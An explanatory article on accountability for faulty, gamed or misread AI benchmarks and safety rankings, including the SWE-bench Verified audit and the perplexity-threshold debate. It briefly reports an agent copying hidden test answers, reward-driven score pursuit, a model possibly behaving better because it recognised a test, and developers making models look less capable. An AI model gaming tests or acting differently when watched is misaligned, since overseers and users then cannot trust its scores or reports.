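# Accountability for errors and gaming in AI benchmarks and safety rankings

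## What is published, who publishes it and what accountability means

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers, companies and officials use to compare AI models. Benchmarks have shaped the field for decades. In 2012 a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and the result started the boom in deep learning, as Quanta Magazine recounts in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The companies that train and release models, known as developers, now put benchmark scores in their launch announcements, and newspapers copy the scores. Other organisations compile scores into public rankings, and some grade the developers themselves on safety.

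People act on rankings, though no law obliges buyers or developers to do so. Many of the numbers have turned out to be wrong, inflated, or correct but badly misunderstood. Who is accountable for this is much less settled than it would be for faulty company accounts.

### From answers to a score

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition in which a benchmark combines test datasets with a metric. The datasets pair each input with the desired output, and the metric turns successes and failures into a number. Together they represent a wider task or ability, and researchers typically settle on them as a shared way of comparing models.

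One task in a coding benchmark might be to write a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the median. The model sees this instruction but not the tests, which the benchmark's authors have prepared, say five lists of numbers with the right median for each. A program runs the model's code on the five lists and compares the results with the authors' answers. The task counts as solved only if all five results match. A model that solves 350 of the benchmark's 500 tasks scores 70%.

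Nobody reads the code, so the test is easy to repeat on the next model, but the result depends entirely on the five lists. The median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5 by the usual convention. If the answer key has 2 instead, correct code fails, which is a false rejection. If all five lists have an odd number of entries, code that cannot handle a list of even length passes, which is a false acceptance.

### Four kinds of publication

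The coding benchmark above is static, which means every model faces the same questions. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, is a current example. The research group Epoch AI tests models on it with one standard scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the hardest tier and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

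A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models, either by benchmark score or by users' votes. The best-known voting site is Arena, formerly LMArena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals the names only after the vote, and votes on named models do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength. The chance that one model beats another is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first model's strength minus the second's. This chance is one half when the strengths are equal.

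A single ranking of this kind doesn't show how tastes are distributed. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of users rank six models in one order and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The majority's favourite tops the table and the minority's comes last. A second population, with more varied tastes, produces the same head-to-head results and therefore the same table, but everyone in it can find their favourite among the top three models.

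The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability, according to Epoch AI. Epoch first converts every score to a range from 0 to 1, with random guessing at zero, so 70% on a test with four options per question becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.6. It then fits a statistical model, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), that places the abilities of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. This is possible because the benchmarks overlap in the models they test. If models that do well on one test mostly fail another, the second test is harder, and success on it places a model higher on the scale. Epoch can therefore compare models released years apart, even after the older tests have become too easy to distinguish new models. Epoch does not run all the tests itself, so a mistake in an outside source can pass into the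 index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists outside leaderboards among its sources and, for older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, scores that developers reported.

Safety rankings grade companies or models on safety. For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine developers from A to F on matters such as risk assessment and governance. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Although both are called indexes, Epoch's is calculated from test results, while the institute's consists of expert judgements based only partly on test results.

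### Indicators and soft law

Published rankings covered countries long before they covered AI developers. Davis, Kingsbury and Merry (2012), in *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance*, examined the World Bank's Doing Business rankings and the United Nations' Human Development Index. They define an indicator as "a named collection of rank-ordered data" that is supposed to show how well units such as countries or companies have done or can be expected to do. Its makers simplify raw data about something complex, and people can use the result to compare the units and evaluate them against a standard.

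In their census example, a table of how many people fall into each age group is not an indicator. It becomes one when someone divides the number of young and old people by the number of working age, calls the result a "dependency ratio", and calculates it for other countries too. By the same reasoning, a spreadsheet of passes and failures on 500 coding tasks becomes an indicator when someone builds a named leaderboard from it. All four kinds of publication qualify, including letter grades, because the definition covers broad categories as long as they are ordered.

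Calling a score a "capabilities index" or a "safety index" asserts that capability or safety is a single thing and that the number measures it. Simplifying results into a score also leaves out doubts about them. Whoever wrote the answer key for the median task may have been unsure how to treat lists of even length, but a reader who sees "70%" can't know that.

Soft law means norms and measures that influence conduct although no one has a legal duty to follow them. Codes of conduct and voluntary standards are the usual examples. A ranking is a less obvious example because it looks like a report of facts, but its grades imply a standard. The Future of Life Institute makes its standard explicit by telling each company how to earn a better grade. It advises OpenAI, for example, to remove the leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI is free to ignore this advice,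 but if it made the change to improve its grade, the ranking would have influenced its conduct as a rule would.

Benchmarks are not entirely separate from binding law. Eriksson and colleagues list several provisions of the EU's AI Act that involve benchmarks, including those for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Developers of such models are legally required to evaluate them, but not to do well on Arena.

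### The chain from task writer to user

Several parties help produce a score, starting with those who write the tasks. These may be university groups, evaluation companies, hired specialists or, on Arena, the users. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that writing tasks is getting harder. A question separates two models only if its difficulty is near the limit of what the best models can do, so as models improve, more of the useful questions are ones that only a few experts can write. Presumably few other people can check them either.

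Funding can come from governments, foundations, investors or the developers themselves. Google DeepMind, for instance, funded the paper behind Epoch's index, though Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product. The organisation that runs the test may be the publisher (the organisation that issues the benchmark, leaderboard or safety ranking), an outside laboratory or the developer. These roles often overlap. Arena, for example, ranks developers' models and earns its income by selling evaluations to customers that include developers.

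Developers publish tables of scores when they launch a model, and journalists repeat them, sometimes adding mistakes. In November 2026 Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* listed a score of 74.6% on a test of scientific research under Claude Fable 5.2, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* credited the same score to Mythos 5.2. The two are one model with different safeguards, so the mistake may be harmless. A story about the safety index from the news agency AFP, which NDTV ran as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, contained a worse one. It placed DeepSeek just behind xAI, which was seventh, but several paragraphs later said DeepSeek was fifth. The institute's own scorecard puts DeepSeek second from last.

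Buyers, researchers, investors and regulators rely on the published results, and so do developers. LMArena has told its users that their votes already influence which models developers release.

These parties have different information. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that developers have user data and internal test results as well as the public scores. Regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and rely on public scores, incident reports and press coverage. Consumers use scores as stand-ins for qualities they cannot assess. The people who most need accurate scores are therefore often the least able to notice when a score is wrong.

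### Accountability and liability

People often call an organisation "accountable" as a compliment, meaning that it behaves openly and responsibly. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue and separates it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which someone can call an organisation to account. One can check whether such a mechanism exists, while whether an organisation has the virtue is a matter of opinion.

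The check comes from an earlier article, Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), and requires an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum could be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist. Both the obligation and the consequences can be informal, and bad publicity counts as a consequence. Consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. Transparency is not enough, because an organisation can publish everything it has and still face no one with the standing to question it.

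In the case of the safety index, accountability could run in either direction. If the developers are the actors, the institute is a would-be forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose a consequence of sorts, a bad grade. The weak point is the developers' obligation to answer. NDTV reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the institute's survey.

The institute can also be treated as the actor in an accountability relationship. It gives an email address for corrections, but that does not oblige it to reply. When AFP asked Mistral about its last place, the company objected that the index's framework does not suit its approach. The institute's president responded in the same story that Mistral had left repeated requests unanswered. AFP served as something like a forum, but only for that one article. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recommends a more durable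 arrangement, in which regulators provide venues where the various people with a stake in an evaluation can contest decisions.

Legal liability is narrower than accountability. A company is liable when a court can order it to pay damages or a penalty because it broke a legal rule. Bovens treats courts as one of at least five types of forum, along with political, administrative, professional and social ones. Accountability and liability can each occur without the other. A conference that makes researchers withdraw a faulty benchmark paper has held them to account without a court. A company that settles a lawsuit may pay without explaining anything.

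A long chain of parties also creates what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which outsiders cannot work out who contributed what to a bad result. Accountability for a failed score requires establishing who caused the failure, who could have found it, who was harmed by it and who must correct it. The answers depend on the kind of failure.

### Error, gaming and misreading

An error is an unintended fault in the test, the scoring or the reporting. One example is the wrong median in the answer key, which the key's authors caused. Whoever holds the key is best placed to find such an error, and may be the only one who can if the tests are private. The error first harms the developer whose correct code failed, then buyers who passed over a better model. The publisher can fix the key and recalculate the scores, but by then the old figure may be in advertisements, news stories and other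 people's indexes.

Gaming means raising a score by some route other than getting better at the task. A developer might train a model on leaked test questions, or test many versions and publish only the best result. Sometimes no person intends it, as when an AI agent finds the five hidden lists and copies out the medians. Publishers may also skew scores, and *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that designers may, deliberately or not, choose examples that favour particular kinds of model. Seven of the eight researchers whose interviews *The Trust Paradox* (2026) draws on were aware of gaming, though this is a very small sample. The developer usually has the best evidence of gaming but the least reason to look for it, and the gaming harms rivals and buyers. The developer could withdraw a gamed score or the publisher could remove it, but it is often unclear whether either has a duty to do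 so.

Misreading means drawing a wrong conclusion from a correct score. A manager sees 70% on the coding benchmark and decides that the model can do 70% of a programmer's job. Someone else takes Anthropic's C+ as a measure of how safe Claude is, although according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the grades do not certify how safely individual models perform. The reader made the mistake, but a publisher that chose a grand name or a developer that left out the caveats may have contributed. The reader and anyone who depends on the reader's decision bear the consequences. Since the score is already correct, the remedy has to be a better explanation, and it is hard to say who is responsible for providing it.

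It can be impossible to tell error from gaming by looking at a score alone. Esposito and Zhang write a model's score as s = q + ξ + ε/B, where q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, ε is random noise and B is the validity of the benchmark, so noise grows as validity falls. A lenient test and a developer who trained on the answers both increase ξ. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, raises the score whether the developer put them there on purpose or collected them by accident with other web data. Telling these cases apart requires other evidence, such as the answer key, the training data or the log of what an agent did, and the publisher or the developer holds most of it.

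## How a score with no legal force reaches a release decision

A developer's release decision covers whether, when, in what version and with what restrictions to make a model available. No law ties that decision to leaderboard rank. A published score can still affect it if the developer expects customers, investors or officials to act on the score, or has itself promised to act on certain results. Social scientists have studied this kind of influence in rankings of countries and universities.

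### Influence without authority

Davis and colleagues count the publishers of indicators among those who govern, even if they cannot command anyone. A state can use force and a lender can withhold money, but a publisher mostly depends on other people to act. It can change how investors or voters treat a country, or persuade the country's own officials if they regard it as an expert.

Publishing an indicator sets a standard and applies it in one step. A standards body normally agrees on a rule first and leaves others to check who complies. A ranking shows each country where it stands and what counts as improvement, though the countries may never have negotiated the rule. Because the ranking names them, each country has a direct interest in challenging its result.

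Indicators affect some decisions more strongly than others. The World Bank uses its governance indicators to allocate its own aid, and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, uses them for its grants. The World Bank has also claimed that many countries reformed their laws simply because it published and promoted its Doing Business ranking, which it has since discontinued. That influence depended on governments expecting foreign investors and domestic lobbyists to notice their rank. Davis and colleagues think most prominent indicators work even less directly, through professional and public opinion, and that few decisions follow an indicator mechanically. This makes the influence hard to prove. A government that had already planned a reform could cite the ranking as its reason, and the World Bank had an interest in believing that explanation.

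Decision makers like indicators because they save effort, produce consistent answers and look impartial. Anyone who dislikes their rank can refuse to supply data, criticise the method or publish a rival indicator. People with technical training have an advantage in these disputes, which can fail to address the larger question of whether the indicator is based on the right idea of a good country.

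In *rating the rankings*, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder (2009) describe how American universities and law schools respond to being ranked by the magazine U.S. News & World Report. The educators they describe mostly object to the methods but cannot ignore how a change in rank affects applications, alumni opinion and employers' interest. A new list can bring champagne and bonuses, or emergency meetings and fears of dismissal.

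This is called reactivity, the tendency of people and organisations to change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. One mechanism behind it is the self-fulfilling prophecy. If two schools are equally good but strong applicants prefer the higher-ranked one, that school gets better students, and the difference shows up in the next ranking. The other mechanism is commensuration, which turns unlike qualities into amounts of a single thing. Once teaching, admissions and graduates' careers all feed into one rank, a dean can ask how far a new scholarship would raise the school's rank.

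The two sociologists interviewed 137 law school administrators and faculty members. ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says* reports that most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their rank, and that many spent heavily in a kind of arms race. Sauder and Lancaster's *Do Rankings Matter?* documented that rankings affected the admissions decisions of both applicants and schools. This is fairly strong evidence that a magazine with no authority over law schools changed what they did, since much of it comes from insiders who had little reason to boast about manipulating their rank.

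AI developers have similar incentives. A higher score may bring customers, whose fees help pay for the next model. But a developer chooses which scores to include in its own announcement, and a law school has no such control over which rankings U.S. News prints. Findings about law schools may therefore apply better to outside leaderboards than to the tables developers publish themselves.

### Choosing among candidate versions

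A developer usually has several versions of a model to choose from and can compare them on its own tests, on public benchmarks or through private testing on Arena. LMArena says that votes already influence releases, which directly supports the idea that votes affect this choice. But LMArena sells evaluations, so it gains from a reputation for influence. A developer's own account of dropping a version because of the votes would be better evidence.

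Scores also matter much earlier, during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, says that its main measure of progress at this stage has for years been how well its models predict text kept out of their training data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls this measure an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Both men oversee the research they describe, and their accounts show that scores guide development. A disappointing score probably also leads a company to abandon a candidate model or delay its release, but this is an inference.

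### Launch announcements

There is much more evidence about what developers publish when they launch a model. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined 139 releases in 2025 from 11 prominent developers, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Mistral. They recorded every benchmark in the main announcement for each release. They found at least one benchmark for 112 of the releases, and 231 different benchmarks in total. They sorted the benchmarks by what each one's creators claim it measures, because developers describe the same test in different ways.

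Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) each appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. A reader comparing two announcements will therefore often find few shared tests. More widely shared benchmarks included GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions; LiveCodeBench, a programming test; and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

Many of the tests also come from companies. Baack and colleagues found that 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors worked in industry and 39.0% in universities. Among 2025 benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, the industry share was 64.5%. The second most popular category, which the researchers call "general knowledge application", was also one of the vaguest. They found that many of the papers behind its five most popular benchmarks presented good results as progress towards artificial general intelligence, although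 most of the questions were about science and mathematics.

The study concludes that highlighted benchmarks work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. Its counts are good evidence that these benchmarks are poorly suited to comparing models. The claim that developers choose them to tell a story is an interpretation, since a developer may pick an unusual test simply because its model does something unusual. The study covers one year and leaves out model cards, the longer documents in which developers often report safety tests. One author did the classification, and the others reviewed it.

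The history of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, partly supports this interpretation. Scores rose from 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to Understanding AI. Faulty questions make it impossible to score much above 93% honestly. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores, presumably because the scores were no longer rising, an option that a law school with a stalled rank doesn't have.

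Announcements are good evidence that developers expect scores to persuade people, but they reveal little about whether a score determined the release, because a company has normally decided to launch before it writes the announcement. The 27 releases without a highlighted benchmark also show that developers can launch without highlighting one.

### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

Some developers have frontier safety frameworks, company guidelines for anticipating and managing severe risks, in which they promise in advance to act on test results. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a framework sets out when the company will test its models and how it will use the results in decisions about development and deployment. It also names capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical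 training make and use biological weapons.

In one possible test, novices simulate a core sequence of steps in a biological attack, with and without access to the model. The test measures how much access raises their success rate. If 10% succeed without the model and 30% with it, the increase is 20 percentage points. Whether that increase should stop or restrict a release depends on the threshold the developer has set and on whether the simulation resembles a real attack.

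Ordinary capability benchmarks enter these assessments too. OpenAI has tied coding benchmarks to its Preparedness Framework. According to hugobowne's notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used a version of the index that combined internal and external tests when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its Responsible Scaling Policy. False rejections in a launch table lose the developer some publicity, but in a safety assessment they could lead the company to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

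At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 16 companies signed frontier safety commitments. The funder Open Philanthropy pointed out that commitments of the form "if a model can do this, then we will do that" depend on accurate evaluations, and warned that capability evaluations were not on track to support such commitments.

The frameworks officially link releases to results, but the developer writes the threshold and can change it. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objects that the third version of its policy drops the unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer thezvi relays this objection and a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who lists delaying Mythos among costly safety decisions.

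Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei later wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is evidence that Anthropic will accept a competitive disadvantage to delay a release. An index of benchmarks was part of the evaluation, but that does not establish that a score caused the delay.

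Developers gave broader reasons for other delays that year. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one.

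Anthropic is also holding back general release of some newer models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests, improve. The company presumably has to measure the classifiers to know when they are good enough. If so, these releases depend on a score for the safeguards rather than the models, and that score probably isn't on any leaderboard.

### Buyers, investors and the press

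Press coverage can make a number look more certain than it is. Davis and colleagues compared how the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Economist reported four country indicators in each indicator's first year and again in 2004 and 2009. Early stories discussed the indicator itself. Within a few years, the stories mostly presented its results as facts about a country, with almost nothing on where the data came from. The parallel with AI benchmarks is loose, because they may go out of use, as MMLU did, before journalists get that accustomed to them.

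In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue, as Tech Trenches notes. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so this warning deserves more weight than a blog post. It shows that Anthropic regards its position relative to rivals as commercially important. The further claim that investors judge this position by benchmark scores is an inference.

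Share prices don't settle whether investors object to slower development. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its pretraining delay made headlines, but the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy it.

Baack and colleagues point out that the audiences for launch announcements include prospective customers and programmers. Developers clearly think these readers care about scores. Showing that scores bring in sales would require comparing what buyers chose with what they knew, and separating the effect of a score from the effect of trying the model.

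### Governments

A score would no longer be soft law if a legislature gave it legal force, which it could do. Two prominent US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use a different number. They define frontier models partly by training computation, with a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) compares this threshold with a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with computation below that threshold, including some that advanced the frontier.

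Since June, Anthropic has called for a lower threshold of 10^25. But if better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, any fixed threshold will become outdated. This gives legislators a reason to measure capability directly, though it is not evidence that they will. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schonberger and Marco, 2026) argues that AI oversight already relies too much on benchmarks, which fail to capture how models "perform for the test", and favors governing through inquiry instead.

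### Pacing AI by an agreed measure

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed giving perplexity a much more formal role. Pachocki published the company's pretraining results on 22 November and suggested that developers use such figures to set common limits. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They suggested basing the thresholds on perplexity alongside other evaluations.

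Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, the loss is the average of −ln p over the text, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

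Pachocki argues in his post for OpenAI that new abilities have appeared as the loss fell, often without anyone predicting them. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use step-by-step reasoning productively. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Developers have repeatedly had to replace benchmarks as models mastered them, while OpenAI has tracked perplexity throughout. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and stay below it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading the reasoning that models write down.

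A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. OpenAI argued that shared standards would spare more cautious companies this disadvantage, as Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports. OpenAI's proposal for common limits leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what part governments might play, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI also calculated its figures on its own private code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

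Pachocki acknowledges that developers test on different data, that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi adds that companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the result. Anthropic's December figures illustrate the difficulty. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, but because each company used its own data, the gap does not show which model predicts text better.

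Kaplan's reply for Anthropic on 4 December supported shared measures but found three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. The most basic is that pretraining loss misses what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards it for good results on tasks. 机器之心 gives the figures, with capability on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
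|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The three Claude models have practically the same loss but differ by more than ten points on the index. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains from reasoning, and he proposed combining it with other measurements. The figures are therefore a strong argument against limiting loss alone, but a weaker one against his proposal.

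Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to game. Developers usually want higher scores, but a developer facing a limit would want to look less capable. It could make the loss look worse without harming the finished model by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training, adding other training objectives or leaving the test data in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. Kaplan thinks a company would have to sell a worse product or lie to look weak on a broad capability index, and that auditors could detect a lie more easily.

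A company may have an easier way to look weak on an index. It could test its model with a poor scaffold or little computing time and still sell customers a better configuration. Settings also complicate Anthropic's own comparison, in which Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, because Anthropic tested its own model in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. Replacing loss with an index would therefore also require rules on how to run the tests.

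The third objection is that developers who could not improve pretraining might instead put smaller models through much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this more dangerous because a single badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue scores at the expense of what its developers want. Anthropic compared four models that had gone through the later stages of training in the same period. The average score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan rightly calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognised the test.

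OpenAI worries that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this, but expects the AI systems that monitor them to improve too. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether monitoring improves as fast as the models do, which neither a loss curve nor a capability index measures. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

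### Influence or decoration

Developers may decide on releases for commercial reasons and pick flattering scores afterwards. The findings of Baack and colleagues are roughly what one would expect if launch announcements worked this way. A high score also does not automatically lead to a release. In November 2026 Anthropic was using a model internally that scored 186.3 on its version of the index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. Holding such a model back for long would suggest that the company does not simply release whatever scores highest, but a delay of a few weeks proves little.

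OpenAI relied on pretraining loss for years before it published the figures, and it hesitated to publish them because they would help competitors. An unpublished score has no value as advertising, so its use inside the company is good evidence that at least some scores guide development.

Scores first published only for promotion can also come to influence developers' decisions. If rivals keep displaying the same coding benchmark, a developer may start training its models to do well on it, or delay a launch until it has a better version. The law schools reacted similarly to a ranking they disliked. For AI, this is still a prediction based on reactivity, the tendency of people to change their behavior when they are measured, and launch announcements alone cannot confirm it.

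The order of events would be better evidence. If a company set a threshold, ran the test and then changed its release plan, the score probably mattered. If it chose or revised the threshold after seeing the result, the sceptic has the better explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would have access similar to employees'. If these evaluators could see dated plans and test results as well as the models, they could check the order of events.

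## Errors in the tests and what happened when they were found

A developer that follows a test result can still make a bad decision if the test is faulty. In 2026, audits of two leading coding benchmarks and of FrontierMath found faults in a large share of the tasks they examined, including tasks that experts had already checked. By then, developers had been quoting scores from these benchmarks for months or years.

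### How faults move a score

Suppose a model solves a share q of the tasks. If the test rejects a share r of correct answers and accepts a share a of wrong ones, the published score is q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a. With r and a both at 10%, a model that solves 80% of the tasks scores 74%, and one that solves 30% scores 34%. False rejections lower the stronger model's score more because it has more correct answers to reject, and false acceptances raise the weaker model's score more. Together they shrink a real gap of 50 points to 40.

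The formula assumes that faults affect all models equally, but ambiguous tasks often affect some models more than others. A model asked for "the middle value" of 1, 2, 3 and 4 might reasonably return 2, 2.5 or 3. If the answer key accepts only one of these, two equally good models can get different scores because only one happens to interpret the phrase as the key's author did.

Contamination raises scores. If a share c of the tasks has leaked and a model solves all of those from memory, its score rises from q to c + (1 − c)q. With a tenth of the tasks leaked, a model that would otherwise score 60% gets 64%. Leaks can also cancel out false rejections, because a model that has memorised the author's answer will pass even if that answer is wrong or depends on a detail the task never mentioned.

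### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a real report of a bug or missing feature that a programmer later resolved by changing the code. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the change, and must write a fix without seeing the tests. The fix must pass one set of tests that fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and another set that checks that the rest of the software still works.

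Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, and many reports were too vague. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 it published the 500 that passed under the name SWE-bench Verified. AI developers came to routinely include SWE-bench Verified scores in their launch announcements.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). To find out whether the models or the test were responsible, OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

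In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, accepting only one particular way of writing the fix. One task was to make the diagrams produced by pylint, a tool that checks Python code, take account of type hints, the notes programmers add about what kind of data a function expects. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the original programmer wrote as part of the fix and that the task description never mentions. A correct solution with a differently named function fails with an import error before the tests check what its code does.

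In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. One such task comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The original programmer had fixed three problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task describes only one of them, a missing root of zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

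### Evidence that the answers had leaked

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks, from the web framework Django, require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. This information evidently came from material about later versions of Django, and it helped the model pass a test that an equally skilled model without it would probably have failed.

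To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the official fix and 15 turns to get details from each model. Another model judged how much task-specific information each one revealed. Where the contamination looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

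Some of the published examples are stronger evidence of memorization than others. Given only a task's ID, Gemini reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line numbers of the change, which is hard to explain unless it had memorized them. Claude reproduced a code comment word for word, but the comment was in old code that the fix deleted, so any model taking the test could have read it. Claude's example shows that it had learned the project's code well, which is weaker evidence that it had learned the solution.

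OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training. Its audit showed that this contamination was widespread, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points it had added to any model's score.

### What the audit implies for the top score

The 59.4% figure applies to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose those tasks because o3 often failed them, and tests that reject correct code cause such failures, so a random sample would very likely have contained fewer faults. o3 solved the other 362 tasks consistently, so their tests probably don't reject much correct code, though some may accept incorrect code. Nobody can tell from this audit how many do.

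The audit does support a minimum count of faulty tasks. It found faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined, which is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. If none of the 82 can be solved without leaked knowledge, a model without that knowledge can solve at most 418 tasks, or 83.6%. The best reported score at the time, 80.9%, corresponds to about 404 tasks. If the leading model had solved none of the faulty tasks, it had only about 14 sound ones left to solve, although a reader would have thought that nearly a fifth of the benchmark remained.

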